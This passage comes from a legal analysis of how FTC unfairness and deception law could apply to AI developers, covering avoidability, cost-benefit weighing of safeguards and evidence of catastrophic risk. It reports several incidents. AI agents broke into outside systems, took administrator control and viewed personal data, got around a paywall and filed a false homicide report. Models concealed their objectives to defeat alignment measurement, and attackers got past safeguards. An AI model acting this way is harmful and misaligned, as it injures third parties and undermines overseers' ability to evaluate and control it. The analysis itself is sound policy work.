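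Individual users have more control over what happens to them. Suppose a man lets an AI agent organize the files on his laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. He chose the product and could have kept copies. The FTC would have a weak case if he approved the deletion beforehand, but a much stronger one if the agent could delete files by default and he had no reason to know it. Like the borrowers, he probably thought about the price and how well the product worked, not about a remote danger. If every rival agent carried the same risk, he could not have avoided it by switching.

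A corporate customer that chose a risky configuration has the weakest claim that it could not have avoided the injury. Suppose a freight company buys AI agents that need an employee's approval before they make a payment. The company finds the approvals slow and turns them off, despite a clear warning. If an agent then pays a fake invoice, the company could have avoided the loss by leaving approvals on. But if the agent takes money from the freight company's customers, those customers could not have avoided the loss, because they had no say in the setting. The developer might argue that the freight company caused the loss, but that is a separate question from whether the customers could have avoided it.

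The FTC can therefore prove this element most easily for the people with the least connection to the product, because they never had a choice that could have prevented their injury.

### The objection that outsiders' injuries are not about choice

A developer could argue that this result shows the FTC is using the wrong law. The Commission said in its 1984 decision on International Harvester that the avoidability requirement keeps the FTC Act "focused on the economic issues that are its proper concern." It said its main purpose in unfairness cases was to protect consumer choice, or "consumer sovereignty," the idea that buyers' decisions should govern the market.

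On that view, International Harvester's case belonged with the FTC because better information would have let farmers make better choices about how to use their tractors. But in case A, the attack could still happen even if every user knew everything about the model and chose exactly the one he wanted. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Pollution is the usual example. People downwind of a factory can't avoid its smoke, just as the victims in case A can't avoid the pathogen, yet Beales considers it overreach to use unfairness against polluters. Perhaps outsiders' injuries meet the avoidability test so easily because Congress never had outsiders in mind.

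The wording of Section 5(n) is a good answer to this objection. It requires an injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, but it does not require a purchase, a bad decision or interference with anyone's choice. People with no choice meet the avoidability requirement more clearly than people with a poor one. When Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1994, it could have included the Commission's 1984 explanation but did not.

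The lending decision also helps the FTC somewhat. The lenders wanted the court to limit unfairness to deception, coercion and the withholding of important information, and they accused the agency of trying to play "national nanny." The court refused, holding that the FTC could also act when a company takes advantage of an existing market problem.

AI may have a similar problem. Customers have little reason to pay more for a safeguard that mainly protects strangers, and a developer that weakens its safeguards may attract the customers most interested in misuse. But the comparison is imperfect, because the borrowers who could not shop for better loan terms were themselves hurt by the terms they got, while in case A most of the people who die did not choose the model.

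The FTC's past cases fill part of this gap. The children in the Philip Morris case had made no choice about the razor blades, and the people whose email addresses Westby put on his spam had not agreed to it. Beales calls them "innocent bystanders" and writes that they could not have anticipated the problem or protected themselves. He also describes swindlers who collected phone numbers from sweepstakes forms and added charges to people's phone bills. Many victims never noticed the charges, and some who did gave up trying to reverse them.

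*Neovi* is the best authority that unfairness does more than protect a company's own customers from bad choices, because it is an appeals court decision in a contested case. Judge McKeown's opinion upheld the finding of unfairness even though many of the victims had never dealt with Qchex.

These cases show that outsiders can be victims of an unfair practice, but they do not make Section 5 a general law of accidents. Bank accounts, email addresses and phone bills are part of ordinary consumer life, and the razor blades were samples of a household product. An attack on a subway station has no such connection to its victims' lives as consumers. A judge who follows the wording of Section 5(n) would probably accept that the victims could not have avoided the attack, but one who gives more weight to the law's purpose might still think that Congress gave the FTC the wrong kind of power for preventing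 it.

### Whether a warning would make the injury avoidable

A good warning can make an injury avoidable. In August 1980 International Harvester wrote to about 630,000 customers, described the eruptions of fuel explicitly, and offered a free cap that prevented them. The Commission accepted this warning as adequate. A notice the company sent in 1958 might also have been adequate, but it went to dealers, who generally did not pass such notices on. So the people at risk must receive a warning, understand why it matters, and be able to act on it.

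If an AI developer publishes a risk report describing its model's dangers and the safeguards against them, the report could make some injuries avoidable for corporate customers. If the freight company learns from it that agents sometimes pay fake invoices when nobody approves their payments, the company has a reason to keep requiring approval and can easily do so. The FTC would then find it hard to base a case on the company's own losses.

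The same report would help an individual user less, because few people would read 200 pages before asking an agent to organize their photographs. The contracts that borrowers signed also contained the lenders' terms, but in fine print and technical language, and the court still found the injury unavoidable. A short message just before the agent deleted a folder would be much more useful, as long as the user could refuse the deletion.

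The report would have to be specific to help outside businesses avoid the injury. A statement that agents may sometimes enter other companies' systems gives a business little reason to change what it does. But if the developer told a business which flaw the agents had used and how to fix it, the business might reasonably be able to prevent the next break-in, though the notice would come too late to prevent the first.

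No report could do much for the bystanders in case A. Even if the developer published its estimate of a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk in every newspaper, readers would not know where or when to expect an attack. They could ask Congress to act, and the government could stockpile treatments, but those measures depend on other people's decisions. Such measures might reduce the expected number of deaths, but the remaining deaths would still not be avoidable "by consumers themselves." If the attack happened, the report would also be evidence that the developer had foreseen this kind of harm before it released the model.

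## Weighing a small chance of disaster against the benefits of AI

A practice can meet every other part of the unfairness test and still be lawful if "countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition" outweigh the injury it causes. Car crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, but few people would call selling cars an unfair practice, because people gain so much from driving. But if a carmaker left out a ten-dollar part that would have kept the fuel tank from exploding, the only benefit to weigh against the passengers' burns would be a saving of ten dollars per car.

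The result therefore depends on how the "practice" is defined. If the practice in case A is offering the model at all, the FTC must weigh 10 expected deaths a year (a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths) against all the model's benefits to perhaps a hundred million users, and it will almost certainly lose. If the practice is offering the model without a particular safeguard, only the benefits of leaving out that safeguard count, and the FTC might win.

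### The tractor and the warning

The Commission made the narrower comparison in its 1984 decision on International Harvester. Ohlhausen (2015), in *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor*, points out that the practice in that case was the company's failure to warn farmers about erupting fuel, not the design of the tractor. The company eventually spent $2.8 million on letters and advertisements that warned farmers effectively, so the Commission took that sum as the benefit of staying silent and weighed it against one death and eleven cases of burns.

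The Commission did not count the usefulness of the 1.3 million tractors, since farmers would have benefited from them with or without a warning. A sentence in the manual might have been cheaper than the letters and advertisements, but the Commission used the higher cost, which favored the company.

### Apple's fifteen-minute window

Thirty years later the commissioners disagreed about the same choice. Apple asked for a password when someone downloaded an app, and often did not ask again for the next fifteen minutes. During that time a child playing a free game could buy virtual goods, and Apple charged the parent. Apple did not tell parents about this. Tens of thousands of them reported purchases they had not authorized, and some had lost thousands of dollars. In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, and the Commission approved the settlement by three votes to one.

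Chairwoman Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill accepted that the window had many benefits. They objected only to Apple's failure to disclose it. Apple had no real defense when the harm was weighed against the burden of a notice, which would have been almost nothing for Apple and its customers.

Joshua Wright, who dissented, compared the tens of thousands of complaints with about fifty billion app downloads. He also compared a hypothetical loss to parents of $325 million, ten times the settlement, with the tens of billions of dollars that Apple earned from its devices. Both comparisons made the injury look tiny. He thought the Commission was in effect asking Apple to fix every flaw before launching a product, without considering whether it would be cheaper to fix some afterwards.

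Ohlhausen had voted with the majority, so her essay is partly a defense of her own vote. She argues that Wright weighed the harm from Apple's silence against the value of its entire mobile business. If that were the right comparison, a company with a large and popular range of products could injure customers almost at will, while a small company doing the same thing would break the law. On fixing flaws in advance, she replies that Apple was at fault for failing to deal with the problem once it was clear.

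| Case | Injury | Benefits if the practice is the whole product | Benefits if the practice is the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Harvester | One death and eleven people burned | 1.3 million working tractors | $2.8 million saved on warnings |
| Apple | Millions of dollars in unauthorized charges | Tens of billions of dollars in sales | The cost of one notice per device |
| Case A | 10 expected deaths a year | Everything the model does for its users | The cost of a safeguard, including lost uses |

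Wright also considered the benefits at an earlier step of the test, arguing that an injury is "substantial" only if it is large compared with the offsetting benefits. Ramirez and Brill answered that this merges two separate elements. Wright's reading would also let the developer in case A use the model's popularity twice, first to argue that 10 expected deaths are insubstantial and then to argue that the benefits outweigh them.

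### Why a safeguard is harder to require than a warning

The wording of the law favors the narrow comparison. Section 5(n) is about an "act or practice" that causes injury, and in the 1980 Policy Statement the Commission described the benefits to be weighed as those "that the sales practice also produces." A model's help with homework is not a benefit of its weak safeguards. Judge Ambro's remark in the Wyndham case that the cost of stronger security is part of the test also fits this reading.

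Harvester and Apple had both failed to tell customers something, and the remedy was a letter or a notice that left the product as it was. A stronger safeguard changes what an AI model will do for everyone. Wright had objected that a design choice that helps some customers and harms others differs from the hidden charges in earlier cases, and his objection is stronger against a safeguard than it was against a notice on a screen. Ohlhausen answered that product design needs no separate rule, because the FTC's weighing of harms and benefits already takes account of what customers would lose. She is right as long as the FTC does count those losses. No court has resolved the matter, because Apple settled and the Commission itself decided Harvester's case.

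Sometimes the FTC would have no narrow practice to challenge. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards, so the FTC might have to argue that publishing the weights was the unfair practice. The benefits weighed against the risk would then include those that people get from open weights but could not get from a model on the developer's computers, such as privacy and the freedom to modify the model.

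In other cases the FTC could challenge the timing of a release. If six more weeks of testing would have revealed the danger, the practice at issue is releasing the model six weeks early, and the benefit to weigh against the risk is six weeks of use.

### The calculation for case A

On the narrow comparison, leaving out a safeguard does more harm than good if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the safeguard would lower the yearly probability of the disaster, *L* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard. *C* includes the value of any legitimate uses that the safeguard prevents.

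Federal agencies compare deaths with dollars using the "value of a statistical life," which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation has used a value of about $13 million in recent years.

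Section 5(n) does not require the FTC to adopt this figure, or to put a number on anything. In a 1993 report that Ohlhausen quotes, the Senate committee wrote that a numerical comparison would often be unnecessary and sometimes impossible. The committee still expected the agency to gather reasonably available evidence.

Suppose a filter on questions about dangerous pathogens would halve the risk in case A. It costs $5 million a year to run, and it wrongly turns away researchers who would have got $15 million worth of help from the model, so *C* is $20 million. The yearly probability of disaster falls by 0.0005, which prevents an expected 5 deaths (0.0005 × 10,000). At $13 million per death, preventing them is worth $65 million. This is more than three times the filter's cost, so the FTC has a good argument that leaving it out is unfair.

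If the original yearly chance of an attack was 1 in 100,000, the same filter prevents only 0.05 expected deaths a year. That is worth $650,000, far less than $20 million, so the FTC should lose. The filter breaks even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,250.

| Yearly chance of an attack without the filter | Expected deaths prevented a year | Value | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | $65 million | Yes |
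| 1 in 3,250 | About 1.5 | $20 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $6.5 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | $0.65 million | No |

The value of the uses a filter blocks can matter more than the cost of engineering it. If the filter also blocked vaccine research worth $70 million a year, the FTC would lose even if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000. The developer's best evidence might therefore come from biologists whose work the filter blocks rather than from its accountants.

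Each added safeguard has less risk left to remove, which limits the FTC's ability to keep demanding more, as a developer might fear it would. If three filters each cost $20 million and each halved the remaining risk, the first would reduce expected harm by $65 million, the second by $32.5 million and the third by about $16 million. The FTC could justify the first two but not the third, which would cost more than it saved.

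The same method works for the break-ins in case B. Suppose a stronger enclosure would prevent $3 million a year in repairs. If the enclosure costs $1 million a year, the FTC can win on the repair savings alone, without mentioning hospitals or power grids. If it costs $10 million a year, the reduced risk of disaster must be worth the other $7 million. For a shutdown that would do $5 billion of damage, the enclosure would have to lower the yearly probability by about 1 in 700, and nobody has evidence for a figure that precise.

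### When the probability is a guess

The calculation is weak because nobody knows the real probability, and serious estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes estimates of risk from advanced AI as "still highly unreliable." *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that historical data are sparse or absent for unlikely but severe risks, and warns that a numerical score can hide this uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

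Even in Apple's case, where the injuries had already happened, two commissioners' estimates of their extent differed by a factor of nearly sixty. Wright estimated that 0.08 percent of customers had been affected, so a notice was worthwhile only if it cost each of the other customers less than a penny per transaction, or about a second and a half of their time. Ohlhausen thought he had used the wrong denominator. She compared the unauthorized purchases with sales in the App Store instead of sales of phones and tablets, got 4.6 percent, and found that a notice could cost up to 58 cents per transaction and still be worthwhile. The disagreement mattered little because Apple had to show the notice only once per device, which was cheap on either estimate.

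The FTC can use the same approach for AI. If the chance of an attack is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, halving it is worth between $0.65 million and $65 million. Anywhere in that range of probabilities, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth having if it costs $500,000 and not if it costs $100 million. The FTC needs a better estimate of the chance only if the safeguard costs between $0.65 million and $65 million, like the $20 million filter.

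The FTC can also compare safeguards with each other. Suppose a simpler filter cuts the risk by 40 percent for $2 million a year. Whatever the risk, it gives four-fifths of the protection of the $20 million filter for a tenth of the price. Leaving it out is harder to defend, because its benefits exceed its cost at any yearly chance of disaster above 1 in 26,000. The comparison can also help the developer. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, replacing the simpler filter with the $20 million one would prevent one more expected death a year, worth $13 million, for an extra $18 million. So even at that level of risk, the FTC could condemn a developer for having no filter but not for choosing the cheaper one.

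These comparisons still require evidence about the size of the risk. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000,000, neither filter is worth its cost. The comparisons also depend on how well each filter works, which is uncertain too. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition in which people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading developers' models. If a determined attacker can get past the filter, Δ*p* may be close to zero even though the danger is real.

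Averaging the estimates favors whichever side has the most alarming expert. If a judge thinks that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally credible, the filter's average saving is about $33 million, which exceeds its $20 million cost, and the FTC wins. Nearly all of that saving comes from the more pessimistic estimate. The developer would object that one frightened witness had decided the case. The FTC would reply that ignoring the witness amounts to assuming she is wrong. The FTC has the better argument logically, but it also has the burden of proof, and a judge who finds the two experts equally persuasive may conclude that it hasn't met that burden.

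The problem gets worse as the harm gets larger, as it did with the sliding scale. At $13 million a life, halving a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of human extinction would be worth $52 million, more than enough to justify the $20 million filter.

A court could count only harms for which the FTC can describe each step and offer some evidence that each could happen. This would exclude invented disasters, but also some real dangers, because a new kind of accident has no track record before it first occurs.

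### Uncertain benefits

The developer faces similar problems when it describes the benefits. If it claims a 1 in 10 chance that its model will speed up a drug that saves 100 lives a year, the expected benefit is 10 lives a year, which equals the expected harm in case A. Either side can outweigh almost anything the other presents by predicting an extreme enough outcome, such as a major medical advance or human extinction. A judge should therefore ask for the same quality of evidence from both sides.

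The narrow comparison helps because it excludes most of the speculative benefits a developer could claim. A filter on questions about pathogens does not stop the model from reading X-rays or designing cancer trials, so the developer would have to show which medical work the filter would prevent.

Security benefits are harder to weigh. A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders repair the flaws first, so a safeguard that blocks requests to find them could leave hospitals worse protected. The developer could fairly count that as a harm to consumers. An argument from national security is harder to make, because Section 5(n) mentions only benefits "to consumers or to competition." A developer that claimed its model kept the United States ahead of China would have to explain how consumers gain from that, and a judge might think that Congress had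 given such questions to someone other than the FTC.

A safeguard's effect on competition can also count against requiring it. A cost of $20 million a year is minor for the largest developers but could ruin a start-up, and if start-ups leave the market, customers may pay higher prices. The FTC could answer that a small company with few users usually creates less risk, but that answer is weaker when the risk is that a model will help someone build a weapon, since one dangerous user is enough to cause the harm.

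### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

Other industries often set a limit on acceptable risk in advance instead of weighing each case. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000.

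These limits give opposite answers for case A. A plane that flew nonstop for a year at the aviation limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure, so the model's risk is more than a hundred times too high. But 10 expected deaths among 340 million Americans give each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 34 million, far below the level that British nuclear regulators broadly accept. The answers differ because the aviation limit applies to the chance of disaster per machine, while the British one applies to each person's chance of dying. A limit on individual risk therefore does little to restrict a danger spread across an entire country.

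AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and add safeguards if it can. Koessler and colleagues recommend this for now because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. They suggest that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers apply such thresholds inconsistently and often leave out a safety margin to account for tests that miss a capability or safeguards that fail.

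A capability threshold cannot replace the comparison Congress wrote into Section 5(n), because a model below the threshold might still lack a safeguard that costs almost nothing, and a model above it might already have every safeguard worth its cost. The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable," which safety regulators also use, is much closer to the unfairness test. It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until further reductions are no longer worth the cost and effort. Like the narrow comparison, it is about the next safeguard and not the value of the whole product.

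### How much weight the current Commission gives to innovation

The 1980 Statement allows the Commission to count lost innovation as a burden, and the White House has pressed the agency to take that burden seriously. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation." The plan also contained the instruction on past orders that preceded the Rytr reversal.

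The word "unduly" lets the FTC weigh burdens fairly against benefits. A $20 million filter that saves $65 million a year is hardly an undue burden. But the instruction is one-sided, because the White House did not ask the FTC to look for cases in which it had done too little. An agency that checks only for excessive enforcement will tend, over time, to enforce too little.

The plan did not change Section 5(n), and a judge would still have to weigh the risk against the benefits. The Rytr reversal does not show how this Commission would treat a missing safeguard, because the complaint challenged the review-writing service itself, which made the usefulness of the whole service relevant. The FTC would have a better chance of persuading the current commissioners if it objected only to the lack of one inexpensive safeguard and not to the rest of the model.

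### Whether a safety refusal could be deceptive

The FTC's July proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), relies on the agency's power over deceptive practices and might discourage some safeguards. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the theory. Developers have told users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve what users ask for and expect, so a developer that deliberately steers answers toward some other, undisclosed goal may be deceiving them. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception.

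The Commission's main concern is ideology, and its examples include a developer that alters factual answers to correct "historical injustices." But a safeguard also makes a model serve a goal that the user did not choose. Someone who asks a model how to grow a pathogen wants an accurate answer, which the model's developer has trained it not to give.

An open refusal should be legally safe. If a model says it can't help with dangerous pathogens, the user knows he has not received an answer, and nobody has misled him about its accuracy. Developers also advertise their caution. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) point out that the Commission itself quoted Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "trained . . . to be safe, accurate, and secure." A reasonable user would expect a product described this way to refuse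 some requests.

A hidden safeguard is riskier for the developer. Suppose the model answers questions about pathogens with confident instructions that contain deliberate errors. The errors might stop a terrorist, who is not the reasonable consumer that the law protects. But they would also mislead a vaccine researcher who asked the same question and wasted months on the answer. A developer that secretly passed sensitive questions to a weaker model would face a similar but less serious complaint.

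The developer could not defend the trick by showing that it saved five lives a year, because the law on deception does not weigh benefits against harm. In principle, then, the FTC could accuse a developer of deception for having a secret safeguard, even though it could accuse another of unfairness for having none.

Disclosure would mostly solve this problem. The developer could tell users that its model limits help with dangerous biology, without explaining which questions trigger the limit. According to Arnold & Porter, the Commission suggests that a line in the terms of service might not be enough, and that disclosures must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. Even so, showing a short message next to the answer would add little to the burden of the safeguard. Deliberately false answers would remain hard to defend, since the researcher could not tell from a general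 notice that the instructions she received were wrong.

### The comments on the proposal

The FTC took comments until July 31, 2026, and many were critical. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. They argued that no neutral, accurate version of a language model exists for a developer to distort, because a model becomes useful only after its developer has made many choices about what a good answer is. They also argued that the First Amendment protects those choices. If they are right about the technology, the Commission can't treat a safeguard as a departure from the model's natural state, because training also produces the model's willingness to answer.

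The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that generally favors light regulation, asked for substantial revision instead of withdrawal. It noted that developers already warn users about errors, and quoted OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%." It agreed with the Commission's decision to rely on deception. It thought an unfairness case over inaccurate answers would probably fail, partly because the FTC would struggle to show that the harm outweighed the benefits and partly because dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot. Neither argument applies easily to case A, where the harm is mass death and the victims cannot avoid it by switching chatbots.

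Some commenters shared part of the Commission's concern. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) wrote that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it has goals they would not expect, but he thought other parts of the proposal departed from the agency's usual analysis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that some state AI laws threaten free speech, but urged the Commission to use Section 5 with restraint and to consider how its own actions affect innovation.

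At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the policy statement as proposed. Both commissioners had voted to publish it, and the FTC said when announcing it that the comments would help it write a final policy. Public Knowledge and its co-signers emphasized that even a final version would lack the force of law. The FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a judge that a particular developer had misled its users.

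## What evidence could show that a catastrophe is likely

Case A is hypothetical, and its 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack is an assumption. In a real lawsuit, the FTC would have to prove a figure like that, or at least persuade a judge that the chance was high enough to count. It could not estimate the chance from past disasters, because no AI model has yet helped anyone kill 10,000 people.

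The FTC would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by combining the probabilities that someone wants to carry out an attack, that the model gives them help that makes a difference, and that nobody stops them. Most of the available evidence concerns only the model's help. It can show that a model could help an attacker, but not how often people attempt attacks or which targets have defenses.

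### Tests of what a model can do

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release and publish many of the results in reports called system cards. A developer could not keep its own system card out of court as hearsay, because the rules of evidence let an opponent use a party's statements against it.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels. In September 2026 it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the top level, "Critical," for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

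The rating would help the FTC prove that the feared harm is large and that OpenAI could foresee it. But it does not measure how likely anyone is to shut down a power grid, which also depends on who can use the model's full abilities, what they want, and how well the grid's operators defend it.

Anthropic came closer to finding that a model could help people make weapons in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The FTC would cite the statement about uplift, and Anthropic would respond that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic could add that well-resourced attackers are rare and that some might succeed without any model.

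Anthropic could also object that the public cannot use the version of the model that was tested. But if the FTC claims that a company unfairly left out a safeguard, it needs to know how dangerous the model is without it. It would then want the same test run on the model with the safeguard, so that it could compare the two results and see how much the safeguard reduces the danger.

Test results can overstate or understate the danger a model poses. A model may answer written questions about virology very well and still be little use to someone working in a lab. Conversely, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." A low score on a test of dangerous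 capabilities is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But the FTC cannot treat an unreliable test as proof of danger.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A controlled trial can show whether a model's help makes a difference. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

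Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but chance could explain the gap. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

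That range extends from a mild hindrance to more than double the success rate, so the FTC could not use the trial to prove weapons uplift, nor could a developer use it to prove that a new model is safe. The trial took place between June and August 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models.

Even a clear result would have shown the FTC only how much a model multiplies the chance of a successful attack, not what that chance is. Suppose a later trial showed that a model made a successful attack 1.4 times as likely. The model would add the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance in case A only if the yearly chance without it were already 1 in 400 (0.4 × 1/400 = 1/1,000). No laboratory trial can measure the chance without the model, because it depends on how many people want to kill thousands of strangers.

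### What forecasters think

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, it fell back to 0.4 percent.

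On these estimates, the new ability raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points, which adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, far more than in case A. A yearly chance of 1.5 percent does not meet the strict reading of "likely" and probably does not meet the middle one either. But over ten years the chance is about 14 percent (1 − 0.985¹⁰), which a judge might accept as a real prospect. The survey is also unusually useful to the FTC because it includes an estimate of how much safeguards would help.

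But the experts were estimating the risk from AI in general, while the FTC would be suing one company over one practice. In addition, a judge will admit expert opinion only if it rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. A weather forecaster can show how often it rained when she predicted a 30 percent chance of rain, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI-assisted epidemics, and the developer's lawyer would surely point that out.

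People at AI companies have given much higher estimates, though for a different disaster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put it above 10 percent within the decade, the newsletter The State of AI reported in September 2026.

These estimates would be very strong evidence for the FTC if they described a single product. Suppose the chance of extinction over ten years is 10 percent, and ten developers each release five models a year. That makes 500 models over the decade, and if all of them contribute equally, each adds about a 1 in 5,000 chance. The FTC would then have to work out how much of that chance is due to one missing safeguard. It could still win under the sliding scale, but only by relying on the scale's lack of a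 built-in minimum probability.

An executive's estimate may be better evidence of what he knew than of how likely a catastrophe is. A chief executive who believes there is a 1 in 10 chance that AI will destroy humanity would struggle to claim that nobody at his company saw the danger. But because his estimate is a belief rather than a measurement, the FTC would need to know what he based it on.

### What Anthropic told investors

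On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. In more than 90 pages on risks to its business, Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

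The warning about insurance is evidence of how large the harm could be. The FTC could also use the filing to show that Anthropic foresaw particular dangers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes warnings that people could use Anthropic's models to develop weapons and that the company's safeguards might fail, become outdated or be accidentally disabled. But a warning that something "could" happen doesn't show how likely it is.

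Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because if the share price falls, investors will have more trouble suing over a risk the company disclosed. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's is still exceptionally long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. But the length of a list does not show how likely any of the risks is.

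A company selling shares also has a reason to sound reassuring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down the danger to look like a normal company, and points out that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Because these incentives conflict, a judge cannot simply assume that the warnings are boilerplate or that they understate the danger.

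The filing is better evidence where Anthropic described events that had already happened. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into about 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded. The episode shows more firmly than any test or survey could that capable attackers seek out AI models and can sometimes get past their safeguards.

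### Who the 2026 incidents hurt

The best-known incident of 2026 is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed in July that it was responsible. Keith reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was still the most serious example of unexpected behavior the company had seen. The immediate victim was Hugging Face, so to make a consumer case, the FTC would want to know what Hugging Face spent on its response and whether any of its users lost data, money or access to their work.

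Anthropic reported in July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Its October filing covers break-ins by four models. According to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, an error had left a testing environment connected to the internet. One model took administrator control of an outside system, changed its settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

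That person is clearly a consumer, while the organizations may not be. But the known injury is slight. Almazora's account gives no sign that the data reached a criminal or that the person lost money.

Other incidents seem to have done even less damage. OpenAI said its models visited SEC and Census Bureau websites but saw only public information. Anthropic's Claude got around a paywall to collect public voter totals for Georgia. The news site Infobae also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, and that the company's agents tried to fill out visa forms on a State Department website. The false homicide report wasted police time, and it might have caused a much more serious injury by sending armed officers to an innocent person's door.

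These incidents put the FTC in a stronger position than it was in against D-Link, where the judge complained that it could not identify a single incident. If the FTC sued over the break-ins alone, it would have an ordinary unfairness case and could prove what happened, who caused it and how to prevent it. It would not have to show that anyone intended the damage. Criminal law is harder to apply. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes Senate testimony in which the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the main federal hacking law requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer.

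The FTC would have the most difficulty showing that the injury was large enough. Unlike Orkin's fee increase, the AI incidents affected only a handful of organizations, and the FTC would have to find enough lost money, time or privacy among them or their customers to call the total substantial.

### From a break-in to a disaster

Even if the FTC proved all of this, it would not have shown that a catastrophe is likely. It would still have to argue that the same practice would eventually cause something far worse if it continued. For the shutdown feared in case B, that argument has four steps. The figures in the table are invented.

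| Step | Evidence from the 2026 incidents | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter an outside system | Several developers have reported break-ins | 4 times a year |
| Lives depend on that system | No known example | 1 in 50 |
| The agents disable it | One model changed settings, but there is no known shutdown of a hospital or power grid | 1 in 20 |
| Nobody restores it in time | Anthropic's models worked in outside systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours | 1 in 5 |

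Multiplying the figures gives 4 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/5, or about 1 in 1,250 a year. The incidents provide decent evidence only for the first figure, the number of break-ins. If the other three are each too low by a factor of three, the true chance is about 1 in 46 a year, and if they are each too high by a factor of three, it is about 1 in 34,000. A judge could therefore accept everything the FTC said about past break-ins and still have almost no idea how likely a disaster was.

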